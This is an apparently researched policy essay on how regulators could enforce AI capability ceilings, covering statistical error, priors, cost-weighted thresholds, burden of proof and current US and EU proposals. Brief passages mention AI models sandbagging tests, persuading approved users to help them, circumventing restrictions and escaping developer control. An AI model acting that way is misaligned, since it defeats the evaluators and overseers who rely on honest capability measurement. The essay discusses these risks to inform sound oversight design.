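| IQ of 70 | The prisoner must show that disability is more likely than not | The court hears other evidence |
| 150 kilotons | No agreed rule; each government judged the other | In the 1980s, the US alleged "likely" violations |
| 1,000 ng/ml of salbutamol | The laboratory must find more than 1,200; the athlete must then explain it | No case |

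These differences have more to do with the consequences of a mistake than with the size of the measurement error. An execution can't be undone, so the U.S. Supreme Court would not let a one-point difference end the inquiry, though it left the prisoner with the burden of proof. WADA accepts missing small excesses, which probably matter little, to protect athletes from false accusations. American officials feared a secret Soviet advantage in weapons, and a false accusation did them less harm than it would do a court or a sports body, because no judge reviewed it.

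The invented AI model, with 84 tasks solved and a ceiling of 80%, would be treated differently under each approach. Florida's old rule would ban it because its score is above the ceiling. A rule like WADA's would not, because finding a violation would require a score of 87. An official who reasoned like the arms control director would call a violation likely. Under *Hall*, the developer could present other evidence that the model was below the ceiling.

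It isn't obvious what those other means would be. Intellectual disability is a medical condition, and IQ is one sign of it, but the invented ceiling is defined by the success rate itself. The only relevant new evidence would be results from more tasks or proof that the old ones were flawed. A ban on systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", as the summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act puts it, is closer to the IQ case because experts could testify about how the system performs in real work. A court would then probably face the battle of experts that Alito predicted.

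### Where the comparison with AI fails

The measurement error for all three limits was better known than it would be for an AI ceiling. Publishers of IQ tests estimate the standard error of measurement from large samples of people, and a chemist can check an instrument against a known amount of salbutamol. No AI model has a known true success rate against which to check a test.

The closest parallel to an AI capability ceiling is the nuclear test treaty before its seismic estimates were calibrated. Analysts estimated the yield of explosions in Kazakhstan with a formula based on tests in Nevada, much as an evaluator applies item difficulties estimated from older models to a new one. Unlike an AI evaluator, the two governments could correct the resulting bias, because they could measure a bomb's yield independently at the test site and compare it with the seismic estimate.

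AI tests also become outdated faster because their tasks leak, whereas an athlete gains very little from knowing exactly how the laboratory measures salbutamol. IQ tests become outdated too, because people improve with practice and average scores rose by roughly three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, but publishers can deal with this by testing a new sample every ten or twenty years. An AI benchmark may be too easy or too widely leaked within a year.

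AI systems also change between versions. Courts could compare Smith's childhood scores with tests from decades later because they assumed that his ability had stayed much the same. The same assumption isn't justified for two versions of a model. Retesting is easier with AI than in sport, however. Laboratories have only a limited amount of each urine sample, half of which they keep in a second bottle for repeat analysis. A department could keep an exact copy of the model it tested and rerun it as often as necessary, provided it also kept the tools and settings that the model used.

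Deliberate underperformance is harder to handle, because a model can hide an ability simply by giving wrong answers. A country could not hide a 150-kiloton nuclear explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a country might muffle one below 10 kilotons by setting it off in a huge cavity in salt, but that would be a major engineering project.

The IQ cases are the closest precedent here, because a prisoner facing execution, like an AI developer subject to a capability ceiling, gains from a low score. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Texas courts had decided that a prisoner who scored 74 probably had a true IQ in the upper part of the score's error range, partly because he had a reason to do badly. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, as its opinions in *Hamm* recount, because facts about the individual can't narrow a test's error range. If judges applied the same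 principle to AI, a department could not raise a model's estimated success rate just because its developer had a motive to keep it low. The department would need evidence from the model itself, such as much better results on the same tasks after further training.

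## What each kind of mistake costs

Courts and sports bodies require stronger proof when a wrong finding against someone would do more damage. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to AI by estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be. Only the ratio between the estimates affects the decision, so they don't have to be in money.

### When a ban is the cheaper choice

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a model exceeds the ceiling. If the department bans the model, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If it allows the model, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. A ban is cheaper when

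p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the department should ban any model with more than a 50% probability of exceeding the ceiling. That threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, if a false positive is ten times worse than a false negative, and falls to 1/100, or 1%, if a false negative is 99 times worse than a false positive.

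If we assume that every success rate was equally likely before the test, the invented model's score of 84 gives it an 82% chance of being above the ceiling. The department should ban it if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but allow it if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative. The verdict changes when a false positive is about 4.6 times as bad (0.82/0.18). The next table converts the three thresholds into scores under the same assumption.

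| Relative cost | Probability needed for a ban | Scores that lead to a ban | Chance of banning a model at exactly 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive ten times worse | 91% | 86 or more | 8% |
| Equal | 50% | 81 or more | 46% |
| False negative 99 times worse | 1% | 71 or more | 99% |

The calculation can also start from a cutoff score and find how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify it. The usual 5% test bans a model that scores 87 or more, which minimizes expected harm only if a false positive is roughly 13 to 22 times as bad as a false negative. Banning every model that scores 73 or more makes sense only if a false negative is about 25 to 43 times as bad as a false positive. A legislature that adopts a 5% error rate because researchers usually do is therefore taking a position on how bad each mistake is relative to the other, perhaps without realizing it.

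The formula simplifies by treating every violation as equally harmful. A model at 81% is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one at 79%. If the legislature put the ceiling at the point where a system's dangers begin to outweigh its benefits, a mistaken verdict on either model would do little harm overall. This doesn't hold when the penalty is prison, because a wrongly convicted developer suffers just as much if the model was close to the ceiling.

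### Who chooses the prior

The 82% assumes a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, so a model is as likely to be just above the ceiling as just below it. If most developers obey the law and build right up to the ceiling, many more models will be just below it than just above it.

The table shows how much this matters if the model's true rate is between 70% and 90% and all rates on the same side of the ceiling are equally likely.

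| Chance of being above the ceiling before the test | Chance after a score of 84 | Ban if costs are equal? | Ban if a false positive is ten times worse? | Ban if a false negative is 99 times worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | No | No | Yes |
| 10% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 20% | 53% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 50% | 82% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the department considered a false positive and a false negative equally bad, it would ban the model only if its prior had been at least 18%. Someone who considers a false negative 99 times worse would ban the model in every row of the table, and so would have little reason to argue about the prior.

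The developer knows the model best but benefits from a low prior, while a department that wants to look tough benefits from a high one. Drug regulators have begun to deal with a similar problem. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials. It mainly covers trials that use these methods to draw their primary conclusions about whether a drug is safe and effective.

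According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the FDA's draft guidance treats a prior as information from before the study, although people sometimes describe priors as subjective beliefs. An AI department that followed this approach could use test results from earlier versions of a model, but not an official's hunch about the developer. The FDA has also kept fixed error rates. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes, with some disappointment, that the draft's first design method is to calibrate the trial to a chosen false-positive rate.

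Even a well-supported prior could seem unfair in an individual case. Two models that both scored 84 might get different verdicts because one developer's previous models had been stronger. The department could avoid some disputes by publishing several reasonable priors in advance and banning a model only if the probability passed the threshold under all of them. In close cases, though, that rule would favor the developer.

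### When most findings are wrong

If violations are rare, most findings of a violation can be wrong even when the test is fairly good. Suppose the department tests 1,000 systems, 20 of which exceed the ceiling, using a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test catches 16 of those 20 systems and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 lawful ones, so only 16 of its 65 positive findings, about 25%, are correct.

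Of the 65 systems found to exceed the ceiling, 49 (75%) do not, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the department should not ban a system on such a finding alone, because the 25% chance that the finding is correct is below the 50% threshold. If a false negative is 99 times worse than a false positive, the department should ban all 65 systems, which would stop 16 real violations but wrongly ban 49 systems.

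The example is too pessimistic if many of the lawful systems are well below the ceiling, where false positives are rare. The share of correct findings also depends heavily on the base rate (the share of tested systems that are prohibited). If 20% of the systems exceeded the ceiling, 80% of the findings would be correct.

A second test with independent errors would also help. About 84% of the systems that failed both tests would really be above the ceiling, although the department would catch 64% of violations instead of 80%.

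### Error rates based on the burden of disease

Drug trials show how a regulator might derive an error rate from the costs of mistakes. The standard threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whether the disease is mild or fatal. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated a separate threshold for each of 25 leading causes of death. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later published a revised version, also called *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

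In a drug trial, a false positive means approving an ineffective drug that may have side effects, and a false negative means rejecting one that works. Under a capability ceiling, a positive finding takes an AI system off the market, so the mistake that releases something harmful is a false negative rather than a false positive.

Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the severity of each disease with US health statistics from 2010:

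severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability weight each year of illness by how much health the person loses. The same formula gave 0.07 for the harmful effects of medical treatment, which they used as the harm per patient of approving a bad drug. They also counted harm during the trial, both to the patients taking an unproven drug and to everyone else waiting for it. Assuming a 50% chance that the drug works, they found the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

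For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark, in standard errors above no effect, is

d/2 − ln(r)/d

Here d is the expected result for an effective drug, also in standard errors, and r is how many times worse it is to reject a good drug than to approve a bad one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the pass mark is halfway between the expected results for a useless drug and an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10 and d is about 2.8, so the pass mark is about 0.6 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96.

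| Disease | Severity | Optimal false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Isakov and colleagues estimate that the best false-positive rate for a drug trial is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The standard threshold of 2.5% is too strict for pancreatic cancer, because patients have much to gain from a new drug and relatively little to lose if it fails. It is slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

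The result is sensitive to the prior. If drugs for pancreatic cancer have a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the optimal false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Montazerhodjat and Lo argue that the FDA is well placed to set informed priors because it sees confidential data from the whole industry. To help set the costs, they suggest an advisory board of patients, which could also include doctors, drug companies and policymakers. The FDA would still make the final decision, to prevent any one group from manipulating the system.

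The study is a good argument for adjusting tolerated error rates to the danger. Regulators could justify more wrongful bans when enforcing a ceiling on the ability to design biological weapons than when enforcing one on the ability to do office work. But Montazerhodjat and Lo had records of deaths and illness for every disease they studied, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

### Missing a dangerous system

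The strongest reason to avoid false negatives is that some might be impossible to correct. A department can lift a ban it imposed by mistake, but if it fails to stop a system that escapes human control and kills everyone, nobody will be left to fix the error.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues develop this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of such an outcome. They say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They consider this risk unacceptable because societies take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences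 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they propose a deliberately cautious limit of 10^24 operations, below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-R1. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly prohibits activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues against waiting for more evidence and urges governments to act before another warning shot.

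Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Even a small chance of extinction can largely determine the result of the cost formula. Suppose that leaving a prohibited model in use has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a wrongful ban does as much harm as 10,000 deaths. A false negative then causes eight million expected deaths, and the probability threshold for a ban falls to about 0.12%. With a flat prior, the department would ban any model that solved 68 or more of the 100 tasks.

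But if the chance of extinction is one in a million, a false negative causes 8,000 deaths on average and the threshold rises to 56%. The argument therefore depends on how likely a particular prohibited model is to cause a catastrophe. The 10% figure is for future AI in general, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from a single model slightly above a legal limit.

### Banning a lawful system

Wrongful bans can also kill people. If a banned model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients will die waiting for it. Their deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify who would have survived. Companies that rely on the model would lose money, and people could lose their jobs.

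Supporters of strict limits accept that the limits have downsides. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement they propose would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarianism. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of its executive council agreed.

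Someone imprisoned because of a false positive can't get those years back, and a company dissolved as a criminal punishment would be difficult to reopen. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, though extinction would be incomparably worse. The harm from a false positive also depends on what the finding leads to, so the same evidence might justify switching off a model but not imprisoning its developer.

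Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw models already in use. The argument rests on the press release announcing the bill, in which Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of prohibited traits.

If Schlangen is right, bans on these models would not be false positives, because the department would be applying the law correctly. The complaint is that Congress would be setting the ceiling in the wrong place, which still matters here because banning models that people already use would do immediate harm. But a sentence in a press release isn't a test result, and the department would still have to decide how well a model must hack or automate research to have the prohibited trait.

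The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, also thinks the bill goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

### The precautionary principle

Many supporters of a strict ceiling would appeal to the *precautionary principle*, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Lawyers use the term for several rules. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

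*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who distinguishes four versions of the principle. Under the mildest, uncertainty should not prevent regulation. Another requires a margin of safety, such as a guard band that favors the public. A third requires the best available technology unless supporters of the activity show that it poses no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity unless they show this.

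Sunstein considers the mild versions of the precautionary principle sensible but objects that the strong ones lead "in no direction at all", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks. For example, strict testing protects people from bad drugs but delays good ones. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, so someone who consistently followed the strong principle would have to reject both banning nuclear power and allowing it.

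A capability ceiling can create risks even when the department applies it correctly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want a worldwide agreement because development might otherwise continue under less cautious people.

In the cost formula, the strong principle amounts to setting C_FP to zero, so that any chance of a violation justifies a ban. Sunstein objects that C_FP is never zero. A supporter of precaution can agree but reply that the two risks are very unequal. People often pay extra to avoid a disaster, and Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for sure than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

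Sunstein agrees that even a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. *Laws of Fear* proposes replacing the precautionary principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the gravest risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits. This leaves room for a strict ceiling on superintelligence, but supporters would have to estimate the danger and compare it with the cost of a ban. Sunstein also warns that people often focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

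Other industries already have official limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set such limits for AI, because that means weighing harms against benefits for all of society. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a regulator's ratio of C_FN to C_FP would be largely a matter of judgment.

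### Responses short of destruction

If the department can only destroy a model or leave it alone, a false positive does a lot of damage. Milder responses limit that damage and let the department act on weaker evidence. For uncertain risks in general, Sunstein similarly recommends more research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and regulation when it is stronger still.

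The next table gives invented costs for five responses on a scale where leaving a prohibited model in unrestricted use costs 100. Each response's expected cost is (1 − p) times the second column plus p times the third, and the last column shows when that cost is the lowest of the five.

| Response | Cost if the model is lawful | Remaining harm if it is prohibited | Best when the probability of a violation is |
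|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | Below 5% |
| Retest it while it stays in use | 1 | 80 | 5% to 9% |
| Restrict it to approved users | 5 | 40 | 9% to 33% |
| Suspend it | 20 | 10 | 33% to 95% |
| Destroy it | 200 | 0 | Above 95% |

With these costs, the department should suspend the invented model, which has an 82% probability of being above the ceiling. Suspension has an expected cost of about 12, compared with 36 for destruction and 82 for doing nothing. If suspension were not an option, destroying the model would be better than doing nothing. For a system flagged in the base-rate example, which has a 25% chance of being prohibited, the department would impose restrictions while it tested the system again.

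Existing proposals include some intermediate steps. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, an agency could pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. Its director could also tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention similar ideas in medicine, including staggered approval, and say their method could assign a cost to each stage.

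A suspension does little harm only if it is short. A small developer with one product might go bankrupt within months, in which case the suspension would harm it about as much as a permanent ban. An expiry date like the treaty's would limit the damage and give the department a deadline for finishing its tests, although a developer could then try to delay the tests until the suspension expired.

Mild responses may also work worst on the most dangerous systems. A superintelligent model might persuade an approved user to help it, and thieves could copy a suspended model from its developer's servers. Suspension will have little effect if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download. In these cases the remaining harm would be much higher than in the table, and the department would have reason to choose a harsher response at a lower probability.

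Destroying a model also removes the best evidence for an appeal, because nobody can retest it. The department could instead keep the only copy offline until the appeals are over, at some risk of theft.

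## Who has to prove that the line was crossed

The cost formula gives the probability of a violation at which a ban becomes the better choice, but not who has to supply the evidence or who loses if it is too weak. A law can make the state prove that a model is above the ceiling, or make the developer prove, before going ahead, that it isn't. It can also use a *rebuttable presumption*, which treats a model as above the ceiling because of an easily checked fact, such as the amount of computation used in training, unless the developer proves otherwise.

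The table applies the three arrangements to the invented model, with a 5% error rate.

| Arrangement | Score of 84 on 100 tasks | No test at all |
|---|---|---|
| The state must prove a violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| The developer must prove compliance first | Barred | Barred |
| The law presumes that models trained with a lot of computation are above the ceiling | Barred if training used that much, otherwise allowed | Barred if training used that much, otherwise allowed |

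The last column could matter a lot because a developer may want to use a new model before anyone has written a test hard enough for it.

The burden of proof also changes how capable a model can be in practice. On 100 tasks, the state needs a score of at least 87 to prove a violation, and the developer needs 72 or less to prove compliance. The next table gives the true success rates at which each side would prove its case four times out of five.

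| Who has the burden | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The state usually proves a violation if the true rate is at least | 89% | 83% |
| The developer usually proves compliance if the true rate is at most | 69% | 77% |

With a small test, an 80% ceiling works more like a ceiling of 89% if a violation must be proved, or 69% if compliance must be proved. A model with a true score of 79% would have only a 6% chance of being shown to comply on 100 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the chance would rise to about 79%, but writing that many would take one expert more than 20 years.

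### What American law already assumes

In formal hearings before US federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court applied this rule to cases where the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced. The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to sick coal miners and injured dockworkers in such cases. The Court held that this violated the Act, because a claimant has not met the burden of proof when the evidence is evenly balanced.

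Under the default, a department that wanted to shut down a model would have to prove its case, while a developer that applied for a license would have to prove that it deserved one. Congress could change either rule for civil cases. It has much less freedom in criminal cases, where the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of the offense. If a statute made it a crime to exceed the ceiling, it could not require developers to prove that they had stayed within it.

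Congress could get much the same result by making it a crime to run an advanced model without approval. The developer would have to satisfy the department to get approval, and a prosecutor would only have to show that the developer ran the model without it. Courts likewise convict people of driving without a license whether or not they drive badly.

A legislature can also reduce what the state has to prove. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues for strict liability, under which the state doesn't have to show intent or carelessness. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was. Under strict liability, the state would still have to prove that the model was above the ceiling.

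### Reasons to put the burden on the state

One reason to make the government prove a violation is to protect liberty. If people may do only what officials have approved, an official can stop almost anything by remaining unconvinced. When the government has the burden of proof, it must give reasons that a court can check. This also protects small developers, who may have a lawful model but not enough money to test it on 1,000 tasks.

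The presumption of innocence, which supporters of this view often invoke, is a stronger argument when the penalty is prison than when the state only withholds permission. A trainee pilot, for example, has to pass a test before carrying passengers, even though nobody has accused the trainee of a crime.

Developers would also have to prove a negative. A department can show that a model is able to solve a task by getting it to do so, but a developer who wants to show that it can't must rule out the possibility that a better prompt, better tools or a little more training would have made the difference. A law can make this manageable by fixing the test conditions, as the invented law does, so that the developer has to prove only that the model scores low enough under them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the developer's task harder, because it also covers systems that someone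 could easily modify to reach the prohibited level.

### Reasons to put the burden on the developer

The developer has the model, the training records and the computers to run tests on, while outsiders see only what it lets them see. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Apollo Research, another outside tester, did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment. A department that had to prove its case with this kind of access would lose many cases it ought to win.

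The developer also creates the risk and collects the profit. The physicist Max Tegmark made this argument in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Tegmark said AI companies, like drug companies, should have to persuade independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Ball opposed this kind of licensing, partly because superintelligence is so hard to define that a ban could block useful systems.

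In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training, along with the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. This demands broader proof than showing that a success rate is below 80%. It also partly answers the worry about proving a negative, since the developer could rely on more than tests the model failed.

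In the United States, drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, but under a 1994 law the government has to prove that a dietary supplement is unsafe. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed limits on ephedra, a weight-loss stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes. It did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, a delay that would be very long in AI.

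However, a drug trial tests one product for one disease, while a general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses. The comparison therefore works better for a ceiling on a defined set of tasks than for a requirement to show that a model is safe in general.

### Whether a developer's burden amounts to a ban

Some critics think that making developers prove safety beyond reasonable doubt would amount to a ban on AI development. Nobody knows what a proof that an advanced model is safe would look like, so no developer could supply one. Regulators might avoid that outcome by accepting something easier, such as a 6,000-page file that only large companies can afford to write, or proof of a narrow fact that has little to do with danger. Supporters reply that requiring evidence is not a ban, because a developer with good enough evidence can proceed.

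Both sides have a point, depending on what the developer has to prove. Proving that a model is safe may be impossible at present. Proving that it solves fewer than 80% of a defined set of tasks requires only ordinary statistics, and a developer whose model has a true rate of 60% would almost always succeed with 100 tasks. But the critics are partly right about models with true rates between about 70% and 80%, which are lawful, because many of them would never get approval with a small test.

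A supporter of strict limits could accept this as a safety margin. But then the legislature should set its width, rather than let it depend on how many tasks the department could afford that year.

### Who has a reason to pay for better tests

As with machined parts, the party with the burden of proof gains from a more precise test, and the gain can be much larger than the cost. Suppose a developer has a lawful model with a true rate of 76%, worth $50 million if the department approves it. Testing on 100 tasks gives the developer about a 20% chance of proving compliance, and testing on 1,000 tasks gives about a 92% chance. Writing the extra 900 tasks would take 4,140 hours and cost about $830,000 at $200 an hour, but it would raise the expected value of the application by about $36 million.

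If the state has the burden of proof, the developer of a prohibited model gains by keeping the test small and giving the department little time or access. The department would have to pay for any extra tasks from its own budget.

This is a good argument for putting the burden on the developer, but it has a gap. The developer has a reason to pay for a more precise test, but not for one that brings out the model's full ability, because weak prompts and missing tools lower the score and the developer needs a low score. A sensible rule would therefore make the developer prove both that the score is low enough and that the developer seriously tried to get a high one. It could prove that it tried by giving the department a version trained to try as hard as possible, or by letting a rival's engineers attempt the same tasks with the model.

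A developer that pays for a test may also influence the tester. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor but forbid them to make any payment depend on the result. The bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization, which it would protect from almost all lawsuits. Someone hurt by a model that such an organization had wrongly cleared would have to prove willful misconduct. This protection would probably persuade more firms to do the work, but it would also remove one reason to do it carefully.

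### Presumptions and the European computing threshold

A presumption lets the state start from something it can measure. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

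The developer can submit arguments with this notification. Under Article 52, it has to show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the classification stands. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission asks for evidence of what the model can do, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. Computation is a crude measure of ability, but a developer can't rebut the presumption just by pointing that out.

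The presumption applies only above 10^25 operations, but a model below that threshold can still be among the most capable. The Commission can classify such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but it then has to justify the classification. A developer that found a more efficient way to train would therefore avoid the presumption, but might still come under the rules.

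An American law that copied this approach would have to specify what it takes to overcome the presumption. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence against it. The party that relied on the presumption then has to prove its case without it. The European rule is stricter, because the developer has to persuade the Commission.

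Two statutes could both use the words "rebuttable presumption" and still lead to opposite outcomes on the same test. Suppose the law presumed that a model was above the invented ceiling, and the developer submitted a test on which the model solved 78 of 100 tasks. Under the American rule, that score would probably be enough to remove the presumption, and the department would then lose because a score of 78 can't prove a violation. Under the European rule, the developer would lose because it would need a score of 72 or less.

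The European classification also has much milder consequences than a ban. The developer must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but can still sell the model. A legislature can reasonably accept many false positives from a presumption that leads to extra safety work, but would need a much more reliable trigger if the presumption led to prohibition.

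### Proposals before the US Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In the same week, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Both bills would let the government keep a model off the market, though neither sets a ceiling like the invented one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays unreleased under the Act, so doubt counts against the developer.

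The SAFE AI Act draft divides the burden of proof between developers and the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But because the Secretary would have the power to block releases rather than approve them, an official would have to act to stop one, and would probably have to defend the decision afterwards.

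Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. It would put government testers inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Their judgment seems reasonable, since an official who has watched the tests may be better able to block a dangerous model than one who only reads an application. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely mainly on emergency orders, which require the government to act first.

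The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, put the burden of proof on the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) explains that the Secretary could issue a final order against a model only after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

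That version required the government to prove its case, but the model could be out of use in the meantime because an order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A provisional order could last 45 days on a preliminary determination alone. If the department had published relevant test methods, the Secretary would have to apply them and attach the results to the finding. The developer could then challenge the score as well as the official's conclusion.

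Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have required the government to prove more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

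Deadline rules can matter as much as rules about proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate a model before release. The center could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the center had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. A developer would also have little reason to answer the center's questions quickly.

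American drug law once had a similar gap. Under a 1938 statute, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, a company had to submit evidence of safety, but its application normally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. An AI law could use either default, but if the department can't keep up with new models, automatic clearance will let dangerous ones through and required approval will hold back harmless ones.

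### When a company cannot rule it out

Two AI companies have sometimes applied a version of the developer's burden to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, but it added the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

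OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

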